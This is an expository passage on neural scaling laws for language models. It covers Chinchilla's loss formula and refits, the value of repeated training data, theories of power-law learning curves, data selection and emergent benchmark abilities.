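Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that had been trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Some of the poor returns to larger models had therefore come from training them on too little data.

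For Chinchilla itself, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814

The total loss falls by only 6%, but the reducible loss falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124.

This result depends heavily on the estimate of E. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

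| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Total loss with ten times both | 1.814 (−6.3%) | 1.886 (−4.4%) |
| Reducible loss with ten times both | 0.124 (−50%) | 0.069 (−56%) |
| Largest possible fall in total loss | 12.7% | 7.9% |

The two fits differ by only 2% on Chinchilla's loss but by more than a third on its reducible loss, the part that further scaling could remove. The refit is probably better. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The original constants also imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which is the ratio the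 team used for Chinchilla and its two other methods supported. The refit's estimate of E is still uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

### Compute as the 20th power of accuracy

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the *Scaling Paradox* essay for Forethought, draws a bleak conclusion from the Kaplan exponents. Ord defines accuracy as 1/loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, so accuracy, a, rises as the 0.05 power, and the compute required is

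C = k·a^20

for some constant k. The corresponding power is about 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of what one wants from it. But they rarely meet powers above 3, and Ord argues that a problem whose costs grew as the 20th power would rarely count as tractable.

The arithmetic is right, but there are several reasons to doubt that 20 is the number that matters.

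Ord uses 1/loss because it makes the exponents easier to read. The loss measures compression, so 1/loss also has a practical meaning as the amount of text that fits into a given space. Other measures are equally legitimate but give a different impression. In Ord's example, a million times the compute cuts the loss from 6 to 3, which doubles 1/loss but cuts the perplexity from 403 to 20.

A more serious problem is that loss has a floor. If the irreducible loss is 1.69, then 1/loss can never exceed 0.59, and Chinchilla is already at 0.52. Even a perfect learning method with unlimited compute could not double it, so the compute needed to double it is a poor measure of how efficiently transformers learn. Kaplan and colleagues made a related point with a thought experiment in which random tokens are added to the test text, raising every model's loss by a constant. If the constant is 2, a fall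 from 6 to 3 becomes a fall from 8 to 5, and Ord's measure of accuracy improves by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2, although the models have learned exactly as much. They concluded that the distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance might represent a large gain in quality.

Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law with a floor does. Ord also observes this bend, but takes it to mean that returns are even worse than a power law. When compute is well divided between parameters and tokens, both reducible terms fall as the same power of compute, αβ/(α+β), which is 0.154 with the original constants. Multiplying this by the reducible share of the loss gives the exponent for the total loss. At Chinchilla's scale the reducible share is 12.7% and the exponent is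 about 0.02, so compute would grow as roughly the 50th power of Ord's accuracy. That power would rise without limit as the loss approached the floor.

If accuracy means 1/(reducible loss) instead, the required compute grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy with the original constants and the 5.6th with the refitted ones. Halving the reducible loss then takes 91 or 49 times the compute, rather than a million times. This is still a poor return compared with the spam filter, which needed four times the data to halve its error. Ord is right that returns to compute diminish steeply, but an exponent of 20 is far too high.

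Ord also concedes that the real-world effects of AI may scale much better than its loss. Financial returns could even grow faster than the resources invested, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. With the original constants, returns on compute diminish unless a model's value rises at least 91-fold each time its reducible loss halves. Whether its value rises that much depends on what people can do with the better model, which a loss curve doesn't measure.

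### What repeated text is worth

At Chinchilla's scale, the data term makes up two thirds of the reducible loss with the original constants and about half with the refitted ones. The formula assumes every token is new, but a developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again. Each pass is called an *epoch*.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, the largest with almost nine billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. One of their largest models, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion. They proposed to replace D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

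D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of U | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0% |

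Under this formula, repetition can never be worth more than 16 times the original text. Repetition can also do harm, which the formula doesn't allow for. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs got worse partway through, but they chose not to model this.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For models of five sizes, they plotted the loss after a single epoch against the amount of fresh text, then used the plot to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. Tokens in the second epoch were worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh ones, which agrees with the earlier result. After that, the value fell faster than the effective-data formula implies. Repeated tokens averaged half the value of fresh ones after about five epochs for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for one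 trained on 300, while the formula gives about 25 epochs for every model. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text would have given.

Their results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition harms large models more. The harm grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. If the text stays the same, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so the best number of epochs is lower. It fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion. If the text grows with the model, the best number barely changes.

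Chai and Xiong predict that, with 500 million unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs reaches the lowest loss. Within the range they studied, any further compute would raise the loss. They used one training recipe throughout, and other work shows that the recipe matters a great deal, so this may not be a hard limit on what compute can do without new data.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With a standard training recipe, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss. The group then tuned the *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls the model's weights toward zero, and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The part of the loss above a floor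 of 3.43 roughly halved with each doubling of the number of parameters (an exponent of 1.02). That floor came from the small dataset and the recipe, not from the unpredictability of text.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the floor further. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the estimated floor of the best combination of large models and averaging. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight of that size, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so most of the benefit doesn't require running many models at once. The floors are all extrapolations. The 3.43 estimate comes from a curve with three free parameters fitted to four model sizes, though it moved by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds.

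*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights, also significantly affects how much the model can gain from repeated data. The best settings for unlimited compute can require so many adjustments in sequence that training would take too long, however many processors a developer has. The paper's experiments stop at 1.5 billion parameters and three billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on more than 400 times as much text, so a fivefold saving may not carry over to the largest models.

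### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts when developers will have used all public text written by people. The 2024 version estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on and that repetition could multiply its value by up to five, which gives an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

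Uncertainty about the size of the stock has little effect on how long it lasts, because if the use of text grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times as large would last only two and a half years longer. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 3% a year for growth in the supply of text, while pretraining compute has been growing fourfold a year. If developers split that growth equally between parameters and data, they would need twice as much text every year.

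The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining text could reduce the loss. Going from 1.4 trillion tokens to 400 trillion would cut the data term from 0.163 to 0.034 with the original constants, or from 0.075 to 0.010 with the refitted ones. By either estimate, most of the possible gain from more web text would come before the stock ran out. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and they apply only to the loss on text of the same kind. A model trained on all the usable ordinary web text might still lack data on a specialised subject.

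Villalobos and colleagues suggest that if public text runs out, developers could train models on model-generated text or other kinds of data, or use existing data more efficiently. They estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing code into the training text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tasks that involved only natural language.

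### How well the power law has held up

A power law with a small exponent is hard to distinguish from other curves over a short range. Suppose the loss starts at 3.00 and falls as the 0.05 power of compute. A logarithmic curve that matches it at the start and after a hundredfold increase in compute is never more than 0.018 away between those points. That is less than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between runs that differ only in their random seed. If the curves are matched over a millionfold increase instead, the largest difference is about 0.13, which is easy to detect. Kaplan and colleagues' compute measurements spanned eight orders of magnitude, so they are good evidence against a purely logarithmic curve. Still, the two curves predict nearly the same loss after the next tenfold increase in compute.

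The published curves are smooth partly because the models were carefully tuned. When Hestness and colleagues saw the loss of their word models drift above the power law on larger datasets, they took this as a sign of poor settings. Changing the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap. The power law therefore describes models tuned well at every size, and a developer who scales up without retuning may get worse returns.

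A close fit to past runs also doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones. The formula predicted them poorly, and its errors grew with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula, which adds the parameter and data terms, with one that couples them, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. The two fit one set of runs almost equally well, with the Chinchilla formula accounting for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the coupled formula for 99.8%. But when they were used to predict the loss of larger models, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large (1.48 against 0.47). On the most distant runs in that set, the two did about equally badly.

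These rival accounts combine parameters and data differently, but returns diminish in all of them. Viering and Loog concluded from their review that no single formula fits all learning curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental regimes. Theorists have begun to explain some of the slopes. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponents of small language models using only two statistical properties of the text.

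## Why large models scale differently from classical learners

Halving a language model's loss takes about 1,500 times as much data at Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095, while halving a classical learner's estimation error takes only two to four times as much. Much of this gap arises because the figures describe different quantities, loss and estimation error.

### Comparing like with like

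The classical exponents describe how fast the excess error on one task shrinks toward a floor, whereas the 0.095 exponent describes how fast the total loss, including irreducible loss, falls across all kinds of web text. The data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula excludes irreducible loss, and its exponent is 0.28 with the original constants and 0.37 with the refitted ones.

| Learner | Quantity that falls | Data exponent | Data needed to halve it |
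|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, some rule is perfect | Error | 1 | 2 times |
| Classical, noisy worst case | Excess error | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Random forests on tables (median) | Error above a fitted floor | 0.325 | 8.4 times |
| Language model, refitted constants | Reducible loss from limited data | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Language model, original constants | Reducible loss from limited data | 0.28 | 12 times |
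| Language model, no floor | Total loss | 0.095 | 1,500 times |

On this comparison, language models have roughly the same exponent as the random forests that Ding's students trained, and the hundredfold gap disappears. The match is only approximate, because ranking quality on a table and cross-entropy on text are different measures.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) points out that as training data grows, the error of almost any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters approaches its floor as a power law with an exponent of one half or one, depending on the loss. Exponents below one half therefore need another explanation, and Hutter conjectures that it must involve data too complex for any finite model to capture completely. Another difference is that developers keep lowering a language model's approximation error by adding parameters.

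### A long tail of rare situations

Hutter's explanation starts from a very simple learner. Every example is one of many distinct situations, and situation k comes up with probability pₖ. The learner handles a situation correctly if it has met it before and fails otherwise. After n examples it has still not met situation k with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, so its expected error is

error(n) = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ

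The unusual newsletter that the spam filter had to see once before classifying it correctly was a single term of this sum.

If there are K situations and all are equally likely, the sum is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/K). The learning curve is exponential.

Now suppose that some situations are common and a great many are rare, with

pₖ = c·k^(−(1+b))

where c makes the probabilities add up to one and a smaller b means a heavier tail. After n examples, situation k has come up about n·pₖ times. The learner has probably met it if that number is above one, which is true for every k below

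k* = (cn)^(1/(1+b))

The error is then roughly the total probability of all the situations beyond k*. Adding up c·k^(−(1+b)) from k* onward gives (c/b)·k*^(−b), and substituting the expression for k* gives

error(n) ∝ n^(−b/(1+b))

The sharp boundary at k* is a simplification, but the full sum has the same exponent. Hutter's formulas give these errors:

| Examples | 1,000 equally likely situations | b = 1 | b = 0.1 |
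|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 8.9% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.89% | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.09% | 34% |

With b = 1, the exponent is one half, the same as the classical noisy rate, although this example has no noise. With b = 0.1, the exponent is 1/11, or about 0.091, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data.

Hutter's error excludes any irreducible loss, so the exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 are the fairer comparison. They imply that text has a b of about 0.4 or 0.6, rather than the 0.1 suggested by the similarity between 0.091 and 0.095. Text would still have a heavy tail, but a much less extreme one.

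This works only if the tail is heavy. Hutter shows that if the probabilities fall exponentially with k, the error falls as 1/n. When the labels are noisy, the loss has three parts: the irreducible loss, a classical term that falls as 1/n for losses such as cross-entropy, and the tail term. A large model may well have the classical error too, but the tail term falls more slowly and eventually dominates.

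Novikov derives the same formula in a model of human experience and traces it to earlier work on debugging, assembly and repair. On this view, the shape of a learning curve depends mostly on how often the learner meets each situation, and less on the learner's internal structure. The agreement is less impressive than Novikov suggests, because both derivations start from the same assumption and so must reach the same result. It also doesn't show whether neural networks satisfy that assumption. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, because it memorises situations and never generalises to similar ones.

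### From situations to skills

A more realistic version replaces situations with skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, called *quanta*, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. The network learns each unit completely or not at all, starting with the most frequently useful ones. If each unit needs the same number of parameters, the number of units a model holds is proportional to its parameter count N, and its reducible loss falls as N^(−b). If each unit needs a certain number of examples, the loss falls with data as D^(−b/(1+b)), as in Hutter's model.

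Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. Each input identified one of 500 subtasks and contained 100 random bits. The network had to determine whether the number of ones among the three bits assigned to that subtask was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the heavy-tailed formula with b = 0.4. The loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps it predicted 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45, because many subtasks took fewer steps than expected.

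The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model in the open Pythia family predicted well. They grouped tokens that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training, and many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. Group size fell in proportion to rank to the power −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08 based on the Pythia models' parameter exponent of 0.083.

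The measured slope of 1.24 has an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, so it is compatible with the predicted 1.083. However, that prediction uses 0.083, the exponent for total loss, and the theory is about reducible loss. If the reducible loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.35, as Chinchilla's roughly does, the prediction would be 1.35, and 1.24 would fit that just as well. The test is not very informative because it can't distinguish these exponents, even though halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times the parameters at 0.083 and about seven times at 0.35. The grouping method also gave a slope of 1.1 on the artificial task, where the true value was 1.4.

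Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They attribute this to most tokens depending on many skills, but concede that a smooth process might explain it more simply.

### Dimension and spectrum

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, get a power law with no rare situations at all. They suppose that a network turns each input into a point on a surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways in which the relevant content of the input can vary. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N pieces, each with sides proportional to N^(−1/d). If it fits a straight-line approximation in each piece, its prediction errors are proportional to the side squared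 and its excess loss to the fourth power of the side. The loss therefore falls as

N^(−4/d)

This is the classical curse of dimensionality, except that d can be far smaller than the number of raw inputs.

Sharma and Kaplan's theory worked very well when one network learned to imitate another whose number of inputs they controlled, but it worked badly for language. A parameter exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but when they estimated the dimension from the distances between points inside GPT-type models, they got at least 90. Using the reducible loss makes the mismatch worse, since an exponent of 0.35 implies only about 11 dimensions. These results are still consistent with the theory, because 4/d, where d is the dimension, is a lower bound on the exponent, and a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn. But a bound this loose doesn't explain the exponent. Sharma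 and Kaplan also suggest that transformers might superimpose several surfaces, which would inflate the measured dimension.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. With D training examples, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so data and parameters should have the same exponent. They also connected the dimension d to a *spectrum*. A very wide network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed patterns, and the spectrum lists how much each pattern varies across the data. If the i-th pattern contributes in proportion to i^(−(1+a)) and D examples determine roughly the first D patterns, the remaining loss falls as D^(−a). This exponent is larger than the memorising model's a/(1+a) because every example here carries some information about every pattern.

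On standard image datasets, Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relation between exponent and dimension than in their artificial experiments. Adding noise to the images changed the data exponent considerably, while merging one dataset's 100 categories into broader ones left it about the same. This suggests the exponent depends more on the structure of the inputs than on the labels.

### Crowded representations

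*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines a network's width, the number of values it uses internally to represent each token. A typical language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens but a width of at most a few thousand. With so few dimensions, the directions that represent the tokens have to overlap, which is called *superposition*. When many directions are spread as evenly as possible in a network of width m, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. If these overlaps cause the model's errors, its loss should fall as 1/m.

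In their small artificial model, the loss followed this rule for a wide range of frequency distributions. When they prevented superposition, the model represented only the most frequent features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. They then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found a width exponent of 0.91. Since the parameter count grows as roughly the 2.5th power of width, a width exponent of 1 corresponds to a parameter exponent of about 0.4, reasonably close to Chinchilla's 0.35.

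This is a better numerical match than the dimension theory achieves for language. But Liu and colleagues did not study how loss depends on data, and their account covers how models represent tokens but not how layers process them. They argue that representation and processing should contribute about equally to the loss in well-proportioned models, which would explain why the total loss scales like the part they analysed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the match does not show what causes the loss to scale throughout the network.

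### Measuring the text instead of fitting the curve

Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data exponent from properties of the text. Nearby words are strongly related, and the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance t between them grows, roughly as t^(−r). In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√D. The model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2r)). The uncertainty that remains when a reader knows only the last t tokens shrinks toward its minimum as t^(−g). Putting the two together, the reducible loss falls as

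D^(−g/(2r))

More data helps, on this account, because it makes weaker and more distant relations detectable.

The prediction closely matched the curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on a collection of simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Nobody adjusted a parameter to fit the exponent, which makes this the most impressive of the tests so far. The prediction still depends partly on neural networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate g from the losses of trained models. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that count word sequences, which would have too few examples of each context as the number of possible contexts grows.

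### Why the same shape cannot decide between them

| Account | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rare skills | b | b/(1+b) |
| Data dimension | 4/d | 4/d |
| Spectrum | a | a |
| Superposition | About 0.4 | No prediction |
| Correlations in text | No prediction | g/(2r) |

One can reproduce almost any measured exponent by choosing b, d or a after measuring it. Novikov shows that three mechanisms (a mixture of learners with different speeds, a heavy tail of situations, and a power-law spectrum) produce curves of the same form, and concludes that nobody can infer a learner's inner workings from its learning curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives several of the accounts as limiting cases of a single model.

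Comparing the parameter and data exponents is a sharper test, but the data aren't good enough yet. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the parameter exponent is 0.34. From this, the rare-skills account predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the dimension and spectrum accounts predict 0.34. The fitted value was 0.28, slightly closer to the rare-skills prediction, as Michaud and colleagues noticed. With the refitted constants, the predictions are 0.26 and 0.35, and the fitted value is 0.37, closer to the dimension and spectrum accounts. Michaud and colleagues judged the evidence across studies "too messy" to settle the matter.

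Experiments that change the data are more promising than further curve fitting. For instance, some data structures do not yield a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data generated by a layered grammar. A network can learn a rule of this grammar only once the training data reveal the correlations that the rule causes, so the learning curve is S-shaped.

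### Models that grow with their data

Bahri and colleagues' most useful distinction for comparing classical and large models is between two scaling regimes. In the *variance-limited* regime, either model size or the amount of training data stays fixed while the other becomes very large. The loss then approaches a floor with an exponent of one, whatever the architecture or dataset, because the remaining error comes from random variation that averages out. They confirmed this with networks of about 1,000 parameters trained on far more examples, and with very wide networks trained on about 100 examples. In the *resolution-limited* regime, one resource is so plentiful that it imposes no floor as the other grows, and the exponent depends on the data and is usually below one.

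Classical theory mostly describes the variance-limited case, in which the model stays fixed while the data grow. Language model developers have increased model size and data together. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the resolution-limited regime therefore describes language models more accurately, though this could change if data run short. A steep exponent thus does not guarantee a low loss. In Kim and colleagues' runs on a fixed amount of text, the loss approached its floor with a parameter exponent about three times Chinchilla's, but the small dataset kept that floor high.

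The double descent that some classical learners show as data increase also occurs as models grow, although classical textbooks would lead one to expect such large models to do badly. Test error often rises until the model is about large enough to fit every training example. It then falls again because a larger model can fit the examples in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. For linear models, Bahri and colleagues show that exchanging the roles of features and examples turns the curve of error against data into the curve of error against model size, and vice versa.

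Novikov gives a toy version of double descent in which the peak can be calculated exactly. A learner divides all situations into K equal groups and errs only in groups it hasn't seen, by an amount proportional to the group's width. After t examples, its expected error is proportional to (1/K)(1 − 1/K)^t, which is largest at K = t + 1. With 99 examples, this expression equals 0.000003 for 10 groups, 0.0037 for 100 and 0.0001 for 10,000. Novikov warns that the peak in real double descent has a different cause, unstable fits.

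Double descent matters less for ordinary language model pretraining than its fame suggests. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, mostly seen only once, so it was probably nowhere near fitting its training text exactly. Double descent matters more when developers run out of text and train very large models on what they have. Kim and colleagues used much stronger weight decay, which resembles the penalty on large weights that can remove the double descent peak in classical learners.

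### Starting from a pretrained model

A classical learner usually starts each task from scratch, while a language model has already learned from a vast amount of general text. This pretraining changes the learning curve for labelled examples more than any difference in exponents does.

The classical formula for reducible cross-entropy loss, d/(2n) for d parameters and n examples, shows how much pretraining could reduce the need for labelled data. A network with a million effective parameters, trained from scratch, would need ten million labelled examples to bring this loss down to 0.05. If pretraining has already produced 1,000 useful features and a developer only has to fit one weight for each, 10,000 examples are enough. The features must suit the task, or the simpler model will level off at a higher loss.

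Bahri and colleagues found that merging image categories leaves the exponent unchanged, which is consistent with this account. They suggest that networks mostly learn the structure of the inputs, as they would without labels, and that this may be why the learned representations are useful for so many tasks. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining for language models as the amount of task-specific data it replaces. When such data were scarce, this amount grew as a power law in both model size and the size of the task's dataset.

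In *few-shot learning*, the developer puts a handful of solved examples into the prompt and doesn't change the model's parameters. The examples mainly determine which of its existing abilities the model uses. Someone who has to pay for labels can reasonably compare this handful with the 5,000 examples a decision tree might need, but the comparison doesn't show how efficiently the two learn, because it leaves out nearly all of the language model's training data.

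### Whether the exponent can be improved

An improvement changes how quickly returns diminish only if the fraction of data it saves grows with scale, which makes the curve steeper. An improvement that saves the same fraction at every scale just lowers the curve, and most better architectures have done this. Sharma and Kaplan note that transformers and LSTMs, an older design, have very similar exponents, which they attribute to the dimension of the data. But Bahri and colleagues found that image networks' data exponents increased with width up to a point, and that networks that learn their own features had noticeably better exponents than models with random features.

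A developer could also select the training data instead of sampling it at random. In Hutter's model, most examples in a random sample repeat situations that the learner already knows. If the developer could discard every repeat and present the situations in order of frequency, the learner would know the n most common situations after n examples, and its error would fall as n^(−b) instead of n^(−b/(1+b)). Halving the error would then take 2^(1/b) times the data instead of 2^(1+1/b), which is exactly half as much for any b. With b = 1 that means twice the data instead of four times, but with b = 0.1 it still means 1,024 times instead of 2,048, because selection doesn't change how heavy the tail of rare situations is. Selection also reduces only the number of training examples, since the developer would have to search a pool of roughly n^(1+b) examples to find those n.

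Larger gains are possible when one example can determine the answers to many cases. When a learner must locate a cut-off on a line, its error falls as 1/n with n randomly chosen examples, but if it always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval, it halves its uncertainty each time. Novikov lists active selection of examples among the few conditions that produce exponential learning curves.

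Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed in both theory and practice that curating data can beat power-law scaling. In their experiments with image classifiers, they ranked the training examples to decide which to discard. The result depends on a good ranking, and most of the existing methods they tried worked poorly on ImageNet, a large image collection. For language models, Marion and colleagues (2023) reported that training on the best 30% of a text collection, as ranked by another model's perplexity, could outperform training on all of it. This gain is useful, but it doesn't establish a steeper curve, which would require the advantage to keep growing over a wide range of scales.

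The best selection also depends on the training budget. In one of Novikov's examples, four situations occur with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With two training examples, the best selection leaves out the two rarest situations. With 20, matching the natural frequencies gives an expected error of 2.4%, whereas showing all four situations equally often gives 0.3%. A filter that helps a small training run by removing rare material could therefore hurt a large one.

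| | Classical supervised learner | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One fixed task | Predicting all kinds of text, then many other tasks |
| Model size | Usually fixed | Grows with the data |
| Where the curve levels off | Bayes error plus approximation error | Irreducible loss, if parameters and data both keep growing |
| Main source of remaining error | Chance variation in the sample | Disputed: rare skills, fine detail, crowded representations or distant context |
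| Data exponent above the floor | 0.5 or 1 for a fixed finite model | About 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Data needed to halve that part of the loss | 2 to 4 times | 7 to 12 times |
| Labelled examples for a new task | Often thousands | Sometimes a handful, after pretraining |

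## From loss to benchmark accuracy

Theories of scaling explain how well a model predicts text, but most people care whether it answers their questions correctly. Researchers usually test this with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A model's loss can fall smoothly with scale while its benchmark score stays flat over a wide range of scales and then climbs steeply.

### An answer of 20 tokens

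Suppose the right answer to a question is 20 tokens long and the benchmark gives a point only if the model gets every token right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20. Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% therefore raises the benchmark score by only about one percentage point. A model that gets 90% of tokens right gets about 12% of answers right, rising to 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%.

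Since the loss on each token is −ln p,

accuracy = e^(−20 × loss per token)

In the table, the loss per token halves from each row to the next.

| Loss per answer token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 1.9 | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.98 | 36.8% |
| 0.025 | 97.5% | 0.49 | 60.7% |
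| 0.0125 | 98.8% | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| 0.00625 | 99.4% | 0.12 | 88.2% |

If the loss follows a power law in compute, the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic compute axis. On that axis, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 37%. The rise can also seem to start from zero, because a model with an accuracy of 0.03% will probably get none of 1,000 test questions right.

Returns to compute can start to diminish well before the middle of the S-shaped curve. Suppose the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of compute, so that each row takes four times the compute of the last. If the first row takes one unit, each added unit raises accuracy by 0.6 points between the first and second rows, by 1.0 between the second and third, and by 0.5 and then 0.1 over the next two steps. Returns per unit start to diminish once accuracy passes about 5%. With an exponent of 0.154 instead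 of 0.5, as for Chinchilla's reducible loss, they start to diminish at 0.06%, which is too low for most tests to detect.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but scores jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less scored no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored clearly above it. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause,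 but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic architecture and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They already suspected that scoring played a part. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks, the loss on the right answers was improving in small models whose scores were still flat. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would rise, and abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

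In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule was the main cause, using the same formula as in the 20-token example. They tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size, but when they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. More test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts, although its assumption that mistakes are independent isn't strictly true.

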